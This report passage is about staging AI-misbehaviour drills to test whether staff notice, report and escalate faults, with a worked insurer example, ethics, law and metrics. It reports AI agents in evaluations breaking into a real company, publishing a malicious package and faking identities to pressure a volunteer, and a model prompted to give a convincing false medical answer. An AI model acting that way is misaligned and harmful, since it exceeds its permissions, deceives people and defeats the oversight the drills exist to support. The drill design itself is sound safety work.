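The proposal is also unclear about what counts as passing. In one passage, users pass if they recognise and reject the mistakes, but in another they must report every one. A doctor who corrects the dose and sends the email without reporting the mistake would pass by the first standard and fail by the second, so organisers should record correction and reporting separately.

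Hunter and colleagues also outline a randomised trial in which about 150 medical students would each have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone. A second would see AI advice prepared in advance, which might occasionally lack information that the students have. The third would see the same advice, but the organisers would make it wrong on one or two unmarked questions and then tell the students how they had done on them.

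To measure over-reliance, the researchers would count the questions that more people answered correctly without AI than with it, and compare the counts for the second and third groups. Comparing overall scores would show whether the drill had made students too suspicious of good advice. The raw count could mislead, because even if everyone ignored the AI's advice, the unaided group would do better on nearly half the questions by chance. The trial is also small. With 50 students per group, average scores would have to differ by a little over half a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is a lot to expect from one or two planted errors. An optional fourth group, suggested in a footnote, would see the planted errors but get no feedback. That group seems worth including, because without it nobody could tell whether the errors or the feedback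 caused any change.

### Support for the idea, and the missing evidence

Some regulators already recommend similar drills. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions, includes regular "red team" injections of anomalies and a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond. It limits these tests to cases where they would not impair operators' performance or affect any individual. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends simulated anomalies to keep operators alert and cites airport threat projection as an example. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which a reviewer who disagrees with an AI system receives deliberately misleading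 information. None of the three reports a trial with AI systems.

Researchers have planted many AI errors, but mostly outside ordinary work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most writing on human oversight of AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups the user studies it reviews by whether they focus on scepticism, verification or reliance, and has no group for reporting an error to somebody else.

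One experiment is relevant to the worry that drills will discourage people from using AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI system to generate diagrams, with errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. A drill that affects one email in a thousand should have a much weaker effect, although a single planted error may be more memorable than several accidental ones.

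### Four ways to produce the misbehavior

Organisers can edit an assistant's output by hand, replay a script, instruct the model to make mistakes, or give staff a separate copy of the assistant. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody appears to have compared these four methods in a drill.

| Method | Realism | Repeatability | Risk of unplanned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-edited output: a person changes a genuine answer before the user sees it | High if the edit matches the assistant's style | Good, but each edit takes time | Low |
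| Scripted replay: software displays text written in advance | High for summaries and logs, poor in conversation | Very good | Very low |
| Instruction to err: a hidden prompt tells the live model to make a mistake | High, even in conversation | Poor | Moderate for advice, high if the model can act |
| Separate copy: staff work with a duplicate on invented data | Fairly high, unless staff notice the invented data | Depends on how the copy produces the error | Low if the copy is truly isolated |

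Hand-editing works for emails and reports, where a delay of a few minutes goes unnoticed, but it is impractical in a live chat because someone would have to sit between the user and the assistant all day.

A script gives everybody the same anomaly, which makes results easy to compare. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues worked in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment's AI product was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. That is a limitation for anyone evaluating a product, but a drill needs to measure this kind of response. The weakness of a script is that an employee may ask the real assistant about a scripted message, and it may reply that it never sent one. Organisers therefore need a few prepared answers.

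Instructing the model is easier to scale. Hunter and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that usually answers a particular exam question about heart sounds correctly. They told it to mislead the user with a convincing false answer and said this was part of a helpful academic exercise. The model named the wrong heart condition and invented a reason. But the prompt doesn't control which error the model makes, so one doctor might see a harmless slip and another a recommendation for a dangerous dose. The model might also refuse, or admit the deception when the user asks. Someone also has to remember to remove the prompt afterwards.

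A good compromise is to have a model write 50 faulty drafts, let an expert choose the suitable ones, and use those as a script. The organisers get variety without much writing, and they know every error before participants see it.

A separate copy is most useful when staff need to interact with the assistant at length, or when the work is too dangerous for a drill on the real system. Its safety depends on the isolation, which can fail.

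### Why the assistant should only appear to act

When a seeded anomaly involves an action, such as a payment nobody requested or a deleted file, scripted text is the safest way to stage it. For example, a summary that falsely mentions a changed bank account can test whether staff notice and report the change, with no payment to reverse. But anyone who looks up the record will find the old account number, so organisers should decide in advance how to count a person who checks, finds nothing wrong and moves on.

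Telling a live model that it is in an exercise is a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website domain, and the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

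Anthropic first judged these incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers reran the malicious-package case from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

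The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had allowed internet access on purpose. According to the *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model's restraint.

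All of these models had instructions to hack something, and the usual misuse filters were off. An office assistant told to get a figure wrong is very unlikely to do anything comparable. But scripting the planted action removes even that small risk and takes little effort, so there is rarely a good reason to have a live model do it.

The incidents also suggest two checks for scripted drills. An engineer should test the assistant's access by trying to change a record with its login, since the settings page may be wrong. Organisers should search for every invented name, phone number and email address, in case any belong to real people.

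### The control team and the safety procedure

Financial firms already run secret tests on their own staff and systems. Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for simulated cyberattacks, a small control team leads each test, and the ECB says its members are the only people in the organisation who know about it. A separate team at the supervising authority checks that the test meets the rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) covers the control team's composition, confidentiality and the handling of escalations. EU law requires some financial firms to run such tests, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets standards for each phase, including closing the test and fixing the problems it reveals.

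An AI drill can borrow much of this arrangement on a smaller scale. The following procedure is a proposal.

1. A senior manager responsible for the affected work approves a written plan. It gives the exact anomaly, the recipients, the hours, the stop rule and the person in charge of the clean-up. The organisation settles the legal and ethical questions about deceiving staff before this point.
2. A control team of three to five people runs the drill. One member can switch off the assistant, and another knows the work well enough to recognise harm early.
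3. Software holds any email, payment or document that relies on the seeded anomaly before it leaves the organisation. A control team member checks each one.
4. The plan excludes emergencies, by leaving out urgent work and by letting the control team postpone the drill without explanation.
5. Any member of the control team can stop the drill alone.
6. A log records every planted item, every report and every action by the control team, and marks each entry as drill or real.
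7. Someone on the control team can confirm within minutes, at any time during the drill, whether a report concerns the seeded anomaly.
8. Afterwards the team finds and corrects every record that the anomaly touched.
9. Everyone who could have seen the anomaly receives a debrief.

The control team should not include anyone whose response the drill tests. If the drill tests whether a report reaches the duty manager, that manager can't know about it beforehand. But a manager who believes that payments are being altered may shut down a system that customers need. To prevent this, a control team member uses the confirmation line to tell the manager that it is a drill as soon as the manager has heard the report and stated a decision. By then the organisers have the result they need, and the assistant can keep running.

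Telling the first person who reports the behavior that it was staged is harder. An airport screener learns at once that a threat was fictional, but an office worker told the same thing may tell the whole room. The employee can instead get a truthful reply that the report has arrived, somebody is dealing with it, and they need do nothing more. The explanation can wait until the drill ends, ideally the same day.

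The stop rule should list its triggers, because people who have spent weeks preparing a drill will be reluctant to end it. The triggers should include the following:

- A real incident affects the same staff or the same system.
- Somebody is about to tell a customer, the police or a regulator about the seeded anomaly.
- The anomaly appears outside the group that was meant to see it.
- The hold or the log stops working.
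- A participant becomes seriously distressed.

In a real incident, staff may have a duty to notify the authorities, and a conscientious employee might do so within the hour. The control team therefore has to watch both the official reporting channel and the routes staff could use to notify people outside the organisation.

AISI's response in July is a useful model for stopping a drill and cleaning up after it. Its staff ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the first alert. They then reviewed every run, worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. But that alert came from general security monitoring three days after the behavior began, so a control team should watch its drill live.

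### When a real anomaly looks like a drill

Once an organisation runs drills, staff can explain away anything strange as a drill. Suppose an employee notices four seeded anomalies a year and one serious real one. If they assume every anomaly is a drill, they will be right four times out of five but wrong about the serious one. This assumption becomes more tempting as drills become more frequent.

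OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its hacking test continue shows how a test can mask a real problem. Something similar happened in Anthropic's malicious-package case, where an AI model treated real security scanners that began installing the package as scripted parts of the exercise. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools later reviewed the model's reasoning and accepted it. People may be better than the model at recognizing real events during an exercise, but both cases suggest that anyone who believes they are in an exercise can easily explain away evidence to the contrary.

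The safest rule is that staff treat every anomaly as real, and only the control team may declare that a report concerns a drill. Staff should not rely on the assistant's claim or a colleague's guess that it is one. An attacker could also tell staff to ignore something because it is "only a test", so whoever receives reports should check with the control team by calling a number they already have.

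The control team should confirm a drill only when the report matches the planted item exactly. The cases below come from an invented drill in which a summary falsely says that the bank account on one claim has changed.

| What the employee reports | Does it match? | What the control team does |
|---|---|---|
| The summary mentions a changed bank account on the planted claim | Yes | Confirms the drill to the person handling the report |
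| The assistant gave a customer the wrong policy limit | No | Sends it to the normal response team as a real event |
| The planted line, and a real customer whose payment has not arrived | Partly | Confirms the first part and treats the second as real |
| "The assistant is acting oddly today" | Unclear | Treats it as real until somebody has asked for details |

If a real event turns out to be serious, the control team ends the drill and tells everyone, so that the response team doesn't have to work out which of the day's oddities were planted.

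### An invented drill at an insurer

Every morning, an AI assistant sends all 120 of an insurer's claims staff a shared summary of overnight changes to open claims. The assistant can read claims but has no permission to edit payments. The insurer wants to know whether a report of misbehavior would reach the duty manager, who can suspend the assistant.

#### Preparation

The head of operational risk leads the four-person control team, which also includes the engineer who maintains the assistant, a retired claims manager and a compliance officer. The chief operating officer approves their plan. The team that arranges emergency housing after fires and floods is not among the 120 and does not take part.

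The seeded anomaly is one item in a list of nine. In it, the assistant states that it found a mismatch with a repair invoice and changed the bank account on the payment record for one claim, which nobody asked it to do. The other eight items are genuine because staff need them for their work. The engineer will insert the planted item by hand after the assistant has written the rest, so the live model is never instructed to misbehave.

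The claim belongs to an invented customer, whose listed phone number connects to the compliance officer's desk. The payment system automatically rejects the new account number. An employee who opens the record will find the old account number still in place. An assistant that falsely states in its summary that it changed a payment still needs attention.

Some staff will question the assistant, so software answers any message containing the claim number with a fixed reply stating that the assistant made the change and has no request for it on file. The engineer also sets the email and payment systems to hold anything that mentions the claim number or the customer's name. This is less disruptive than stopping all outgoing mail, as in the doctors' example, and harder for staff to notice.

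A week before the drill, the engineer tries to edit a test payment using the assistant's login, and the system blocks the edit. The team sends the summary to its own four inboxes to check that the log records when each person opens it. The team also rehearses the stop message, which must reach all 120 people within five minutes.

#### The day

The team chooses a mid-month Wednesday to avoid the busiest payment days. At 08:00 the leader checks for storm warnings, staff shortages and open incidents, any of which would postpone the drill. The engineer saves a copy of the payment records at 08:45, and the summary goes out at 09:00.

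From then on, one member watches the reporting channel and the service desk, another watches the held emails and payments, and the engineer watches the assistant. The leader answers the confirmation line. Service desk staff don't know about the drill and handle each report as usual. If a report reaches the duty manager, the leader waits for the manager's decision, then confirms that it is a drill before anyone suspends the assistant. The leader also asks the manager not to tell anyone else until the afternoon.

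The log records when each person opens the summary, the time and exact wording of every report, and when anyone tells the duty manager. Because all 120 people know their colleagues receive the same summary, some may leave the reporting to others. They may also discuss the summary, so the team will ask afterwards who noticed the line on their own and who heard about it from a colleague.

The drill ends at 15:00, whether or not a report has reached the duty manager, so the team can clean up before the evening payment run. By then 78 people have opened the summary. The other 42 have not, so the drill has not tested whether they would spot the line.

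#### The clean-up

At 15:00 the team sends all 120 people a short form to report whether anything in the morning's summary seemed odd and what they did about it. At 15:30 the team explains the drill to everyone, including those who have not filled in the form. The team identifies the false line, assures staff that no payment changed, and names a person they can talk to. It also tells them that the other eight items were accurate, so that they don't start ignoring the summaries.

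The engineer replaces the summary in every inbox with a clean version, then removes the fixed reply and the holds. A search for the claim number finds copies of the false line wherever staff have pasted it, including claim notes, chat messages and service desk tickets. The team corrects the notes. It marks the tickets as part of a drill but keeps them as evidence of how staff responded.

The retired claims manager compares the payment records with the copy from 08:45. Staff have made many legitimate changes during the day, so the manager looks for changes that were made with the assistant's login or that mention the invented claim. Either kind would count as a real incident. The next morning, the engineer reads the new summary before it goes out, in case the assistant has repeated the false line from an old message.

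## Ethical and legal limits on deceiving staff

In the hypothetical drill, the insurer showed 78 employees a false statement and left it in place for up to six and a half hours. Its software also gave a false answer to anyone who asked about the statement. An employer needs a good reason to deceive its staff this way, and should hide no more than the drill requires.

### What a drill can hide

Organisers can keep three things from staff: that the organisation runs drills, when a drill will happen, and what the seeded anomaly is. Withholding each one affects the results differently.

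| What staff know beforehand | What the drill can measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary behavior, but only once | Staff discover the programme by being deceived |
| That drills happen | Nearly ordinary behavior, repeatedly | Some extra alertness and unease |
| That drills happen, and the date | Whether people can find a fault they expect | Little evidence about a normal day |
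| Everything | Whether reporting and escalation work | No evidence about noticing |

For most organisations the best choice is the second row, which means announcing the programme but keeping the timing and the anomaly secret. Even the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose need no more secrecy than this, because their realism is meant to come from users not knowing exactly when a drill will happen.

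Keeping a drill programme fully secret seems to gain too little to justify the loss of trust. Real faults arrive without notice, so staff who have never heard of the drills give the cleanest first measurement. According to Security Management's *How to Prepare for Drills* (2010), surprise drills are a truer test of how employees respond in a crisis, although some experts advise against them because of the possible trauma and danger. But full secrecy lasts for only one drill, because the debrief reveals the programme. After that, staff know about the programme whether or not it began in secret, but if it did, they first learned of it by falling for a drill instead of hearing about it from their employer.

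Announcing the programme makes drills less realistic, because staff will probably check AI output more carefully for a while. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is or how long it lasts. An organiser can wait two or three months before the first drill, then check whether the number of ordinary reports has returned to its earlier level. If it is still twice as high, the drill will overstate how vigilant staff were before the announcement, though the organisation may welcome the extra reports.

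The announcement may also make people uneasy, but clear limits should help. The notice might read as follows.

> A few times a year we put a mistake into the assistant's output to test our reporting system. We won't tell you when. These drills never involve your pay, your job or a threat to anyone's safety. We ask you to report anything odd as if it were real. We will always explain each drill afterwards, and the results will not affect your appraisal.

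Some people would object to any deception because staff are entitled to expect the truth from their employer. If an AI assistant misleads staff on the employer's orders, they have reason to distrust both. This objection is strongest where an honest method would work. An organisation can test triage, escalation and containment with a report labelled as a test. It can even check whether staff notice anomalies without deceiving them, by having experts recheck a random sample of the AI output that staff have approved.

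Rechecking the assistant's outputs becomes less practical as errors become rarer. To find 50 errors, experts need to recheck about 1,000 outputs if one in 20 contains an error, but about 100,000 if one in 2,000 does. Deception is therefore easiest to justify for rare, serious anomalies, such as an agent changing a payment without being asked.

### Standards from research ethics

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code has three parts governing when and how psychologists may deceive research participants. It does not bind employers, but it is a useful test for a drill.

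1. The study's likely value must justify the deception, and no effective honest alternative can be feasible.
2. Researchers may not deceive people about anything they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
3. Researchers must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when each person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

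A revision of the code was still in draft in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

The insurer's drill does fairly well by this standard. The anomaly was rare and serious, few people would find it very upsetting, and the explanation came the same afternoon. However, the plan gave participants no way to withdraw their data. The control team could fix this by offering in the debrief to delete a person's log entries, and by keeping names for two weeks so it can find those entries.

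*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a similar framework for computer-security research, sets out the US conditions under which an ethics board may waive informed consent. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable to carry out if consent is required. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants more information afterwards.

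Researchers disagree about whether to debrief people who received a fake phishing email. *The Menlo Report* describes a possible argument that learning of the deception might hurt people more than the deception did. A critical 2009 CAIDA blog post, *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, quotes a paper by Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson that raises the same doubt. In 2018 Finn and the bioethicist David Resnik argued that phishing experiments can be ethical without full consent if researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and debrief them afterwards.

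The argument against debriefing is weak for a workplace drill, because colleagues talk and will probably discover the deception anyway. Staff also need to know which statement was false, or they may act on it later.

### Consent from people who depend on the employer

Consent means little if people can't safely refuse. An employee whose manager asks them to agree to drills may worry that refusing will make them look careless or as if they have something to hide. The psychologists' code requires researchers to protect subordinates from adverse consequences if they decline or withdraw. European data protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data. A clause in an employment contract is therefore a poor basis for deceiving someone.

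Weaker forms of agreement are still worth having, especially in combination.

- **General agreement in advance.** People accept that the organisation may mislead them at some point, without knowing when. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider something similar where appropriate.
- **An opt-out.** Staff can decline without giving a reason, through somebody outside their chain of management who keeps the list confidential.
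- **Review by a representative.** A union or works council member reads the plan, including the anomaly, and keeps it secret.
- **Withdrawal afterwards.** Anyone can have their own data deleted after the debrief.

The representative's approval can't replace everyone else's consent, but it is a valuable check because people who have worked on a drill for weeks are poor judges of how it will feel to staff. Organisers can also ask the people who pilot the anomaly whether they would have been angry to encounter it on a normal working day.

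Letting staff opt out will usually distort the results only slightly. Suppose 10 percent opt out, and only 5 percent of them would have reported the anomaly, compared with 15 percent of everyone else. The drill would then measure a report rate of 15 percent, when the rate for all staff would have been 14 percent. In the insurer's case, people who opted out could receive a clean copy of the summary, though a colleague might compare the two versions.

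### When a drill becomes research

US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A drill meant only to fix one company's reporting channel usually falls outside that definition. It comes closer to research if the organisers assign staff to different conditions to learn how people in general behave, plan to publish the results, or work with a university. *The Menlo Report* notes that the US definition of a human subject includes people whose environment researchers manipulate, and altering an AI assistant that staff use could well count as such manipulation. Organisers who are unsure should ask an ethics board before finalising the plan.

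The psychologists' code allows workplace studies of factors related to job or organisational effectiveness without consent, provided the studies would not reasonably be expected to cause distress or harm, pose no risk to participants' employability, and protect confidentiality. A drill does not meet these conditions if its results could appear in someone's appraisal.

A company can also separate its own drill from the research about it. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) studied a phishing campaign that a manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees had already decided to run. The researchers added an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire and interviews and obtained consent for both, but employees had no choice about receiving the fake email. The researchers' university had no ethics board at the time, so they worked with the company's head of security and its works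 council, which represents employees.

### Four cases that went wrong

#### GoDaddy's holiday bonus

On December 14, 2020, the web company GoDaddy emailed hundreds of employees to promise a $650 holiday bonus. Two days later, about 500 of them learned that they had failed a phishing test and had to retake a training course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year while reporting record customer growth, according to The Copper Courier (2020). Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, had offered bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 in a similar test that September and later apologised.

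GoDaddy apologised too, but added that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today", Gadgets 360 reports. It probably did, since criminals exploit people's need for money. But staff don't expect their employer to do so, and a less hurtful lure would also have tested whether they checked the sender. An AI drill should never plant false news about an employee's own pay, job or health, for example by having an HR assistant wrongly tell someone that their parental leave has been approved.

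#### UC Santa Cruz's Ebola warning

On Sunday, August 18, 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent its staff a phishing test with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". The campus health centre had to publish a correction, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UCSC, 2024), the same day. On Monday the head of information security apologised for causing panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages, according to Lookout. He also acknowledged that the email, which named South Africa as the source of the infection, had spread harmful information about the country.

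A cheerful automatic reply is a bad way to tell someone that their employer frightened them on purpose. Alicia Riley, a sociologist at the university who studies deaths from infectious disease, doubted the email, checked with colleagues and reported it, as the test was meant to encourage. A few hours later she received an automatic reply that began "Good news". Riley was furious, and wrote again to explain why the topic was irresponsible.

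The phishing test, which used a false health warning, was realistic. Hughey (2024), in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, told staff that it was based on a real incident, and UCLA's *Important* warns of an actual phishing email about a student with Ebola. But people who have received one false health warning may hesitate over the next real one, and that hesitation could do more harm than a stolen password. Organisers should therefore never imitate an emergency warning, whether by email or through an AI assistant.

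#### Armed-intruder drills in hospitals

In May 2010, an off-duty police officer taking part in a drill carried a gun into the intensive care unit of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and held eight staff members in a break room for 15 to 20 minutes. State inspectors found that nobody had submitted a written scenario for approval and that even administrators had no notice, according to *Hospital drill goes wrong; gunman traumatizes staff*. Clinicians could not reach their critically ill patients until the drill ended. Accounts differ on whether the officer told people nearby it was a drill, but the inspectors reported that staff believed the crisis was real. Three nurses and a respiratory therapist later sued, and the chief of security lost his job, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ICU ‘drill’ — with real gun — was a lawsuit waiting to happen*.

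Twelve years later, the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, announced over its speakers that two armed men were in the building. Staff barricaded doors, hid under desks and called the emergency services. Four police agencies responded without knowing it was a drill (ClickOnDetroit, *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill*, 2024). A judge approved a $13 million settlement in October 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). It covers 50 patients and 90 employees (Campus Safety, *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement*, 2024), an average of about $93,000 each before any legal fees.

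A simulated threat isn't necessarily acceptable just because it happens during training. According to Becker's Hospital Review, two Florida nurses sued over a simulated gunman who burst into their mandatory disaster training in 2021. They said ten minutes passed before anyone told them it was a drill.

Hawthorn's staff responded sensibly to what they had heard, but their response made the drill more dangerous by bringing in police who expected to find gunmen. Before approving an AI drill, organisers should ask what a conscientious employee would do if they fully believed the anomaly was real. If those actions could hurt someone or take staff away from people who need them, the drill should not go ahead. A false alert that a patient's heart has stopped would fail this test even if it lasted only a minute.

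#### Flawed patches for Linux

For a paper due to appear in 2021, computer scientists Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether open-source projects would catch code changes with hidden security flaws. They sent such changes to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without the maintainers' consent. The researchers said they pointed out the flaws before anyone could merge the code. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

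The maintainers disagreed strongly. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, banned contributions from the university, and developers began rechecking its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

This case is the closest of the four to an AI drill, because the researchers planted subtle faults to see whether reviewers would notice. The topic was fairly harmless, but the researchers had no authority over the maintainers and used their time without asking. *The Menlo Report* had already argued that ethics reviewers should consider whether a project could harm people, even if its direct target is a computer system. An organisation should test only its own staff, or outsiders whose organisation has agreed. It should not use a misbehaving assistant to test a supplier's help desk or the maintainers of a software project without such agreement.

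### Effects on stress, confidence and trust

Most drills are far milder than these, and the best available evidence suggests their average effect on stress is small. Schöps and colleagues studied a campaign in which 4,520 employees clicked the link in a fake email and 3,034 reported it. The researchers invited both groups to answer a questionnaire immediately afterwards, and 408 people did.

| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
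|---|---|---|
| Stress now, from 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day, from 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in handling phishing, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |

Schöps and colleagues conclude that the campaign increased stress among people who clicked. The two-point gap between them and people who reported overstates the increase, because those who clicked were about as stressed as on an average day, while those who reported were calmer than usual. When asked directly how their stress had changed, those who clicked rated it, on average, only a quarter of a step higher on a five-step scale. A small average increase can still include severe reactions, such as that of one person who clicked and wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company".

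The difference in confidence is harder to interpret, since people who were already less confident may have been more likely to click. Of 21 employees interviewed, eight said the campaign had made them more confident and four said it had made them less confident. Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026), in *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, studied 41 people in a scenario that included a simulated attack and found that detecting it produced positive emotions and a sense of competence.

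These benefits go to people who catch the seeded anomaly. If only 28 percent of staff notice it, as in the first round of the coding study, most will learn in the debrief that they missed it. Missing a line in a summary may feel less embarrassing than clicking a bad link, but nobody has measured this. The debrief can make this less embarrassing by reporting only group results and explaining how difficult the anomaly was to spot.

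There is less evidence about trust. Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Employees' Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations* that researchers had paid little or no attention to what staff think of these tests. In Schöps and colleagues' survey, 84 percent of those who answered the open questions considered the campaign effective, and only two people mentioned mistrust. These results are encouraging, but only about 7 percent of those who clicked and 3 percent of those who reported completed the questionnaire, and some may have been reluctant to criticise their employer.

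Drills may also discourage staff from warning each other, a side effect that may matter more when the drill involves AI. Eight of the 21 interviewees thought that staff should not discuss the campaign while it was running, because warning colleagues would spoil it. In a real incident, the organisation needs staff to warn each other quickly. The announcement should therefore tell staff to warn each other as they normally would, even though this makes the results harder to interpret.

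### Staff data and the law

A drill log records who opened a faulty file, when, and what they did next. In the EU this is personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires an employer to tell staff what it collects about them and why. A wholly secret programme is hard to reconcile with that duty, but an employer that announces the programme can describe the data collection in a privacy notice. Because staff consent is a doubtful legal basis, the employer will usually need another, such as a legitimate interest that staff's own interests don't outweigh.

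Works councils have a formal say in some countries. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives them a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and a drill's log will often count as one. The works council and the data protection teams of the countries where the company operates approved Schöps and colleagues' study, and the company received only anonymized data. Organizers should allow time for such approvals, particularly if a drill crosses borders.

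Removing names doesn't always make data anonymous. If a team of four has a report rate of 75 percent, its manager can probably work out who didn't report. Sensible precautions are to withhold figures for groups smaller than ten and to delete the names once staff can no longer withdraw their data.

An exercise approved by an ethics board may still break the law. *The Menlo Report* warns that researchers with a waiver of consent may face liability under laws that require consent or authorisation, including privacy and trespass laws. Employment law varies widely, so a local lawyer should read the plan before the control team builds anything.

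### Drills to rule out

Some drills should not take place however useful their results might be:

- Any drill in which a patient, a customer or a member of the public could act on the false output. Drills with doctors' emails belong here unless the organisers have tested the hold on outgoing messages and someone is watching it.
- False news about an employee's own pay, job, health or family.
- Imitations of emergency warnings, and any staged threat to somebody's safety.
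- Anomalies that could draw staff away from people in their care or bring out the emergency services.
- False accusations against a real person, such as a summary that wrongly states that a colleague committed fraud.
- Tests of outsiders who have not agreed to take part.
- Drills aimed at catching out one particular employee.
- Drills that nobody can stop quickly, or that the organisers would be unwilling to explain afterwards.
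- Deception to answer a question that a labelled test or a check of past output could answer just as well.

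## Measuring report rates, time to escalation and false reports

At the end of its drill, the insurer's control team has a log of who opened the summary and when, timed reports, and forms where staff described what they noticed. The results below are invented, like the rest of the example, but the calculations work for any drill. Most are simple divisions, and the most common mistake is using the wrong denominator.

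### Counting people

The summary went to 120 people, and 78 opened it. Thirty of them noticed the false line about the bank account without help from a colleague, and 18 of those 30 reported it.

| Measure | Formula | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | People exposed ÷ people who were sent the output | 78 ÷ 120 = 65% |
| Noticing rate | People who noticed ÷ people exposed | 30 ÷ 78 = 38% |
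| Reporting among those who noticed | People who reported ÷ people who noticed | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
| Report rate | People who reported ÷ people exposed | 18 ÷ 78 = 23% |

The report rate is the product of the two measures above it (38% × 60% = 23%). Dividing the 18 reports by all 120 recipients would give 15 percent, but that would count people who never opened the summary as having read it and kept quiet. Many phishing figures have this weakness. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the company did not record who opened the simulated emails, so the report rates are shares of everyone who received one. They are not directly comparable with the insurer's 23 percent.

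Even 78 is probably too high, because some people will have opened the summary but closed it before they reached the false line. The noticing rate is even less certain, because it depends on what people write on a form. If eight of the 78 had not returned the form, between 30 and 38 people could have noticed, a rate of 38 to 49 percent.

The control team should decide before the drill how to count ambiguous cases. Someone who sends three reports counts once. Someone who reports the line after hearing about it from a colleague has done something useful, but should be counted separately. Someone who tells a team leader but never uses the official channel should also be counted separately.

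### The margin of error

A report rate based on 78 people is only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error around a percentage, and it works better than the simplest textbook method when numbers are small. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

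With 18 reports from 78 people, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the report rate is about 15 to 34 percent. Among the 30 people who noticed the anomaly, 60 percent reported it, and the interval is wider, 42 to 75 percent, because the group is smaller.

The formula assumes that the 78 people acted independently, but colleagues talk to each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The interval also applies only to this anomaly, and a different false line on a different Wednesday could easily produce a rate outside it.

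### Timing the chain

Three intervals describe the organisation's response, all starting when the first person encounters the anomaly. Time to first report ends when a report reaches the official channel. Time to escalation ends when somebody informs a person who has the authority to act, and time to containment ends when that person restricts or stops the system. Recording triage times also helps, since reports often wait at that stage.

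| Event | Clock time | Since first exposure | Since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person opens the summary | 09:02 | – | – |
| First report arrives | 09:13 | 11 min | 11 min |
| Service desk judges the report to be serious | 09:57 | 55 min | 44 min |
| Duty manager hears about it | 12:12 | 3 h 10 min | 2 h 15 min |
| Duty manager orders the assistant's suspension | 12:42 | 3 h 40 min | 30 min |

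The slowest step was getting the report from triage to the duty manager, which took 61 percent of the total time. Training staff to report faster would barely have helped, because even if someone had reported the line the instant it appeared, the manager would have heard only 11 minutes sooner. The insurer should instead find out where the report was between 09:57 and 12:12, which the service desk's records may show.

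The last row measures the time to the decision to suspend the assistant. It doesn't include the shutdown, because under the drill's plan the control team's leader told the manager about the drill before anyone suspended the assistant. To time the shutdown, the insurer could have the manager suspend a test copy.

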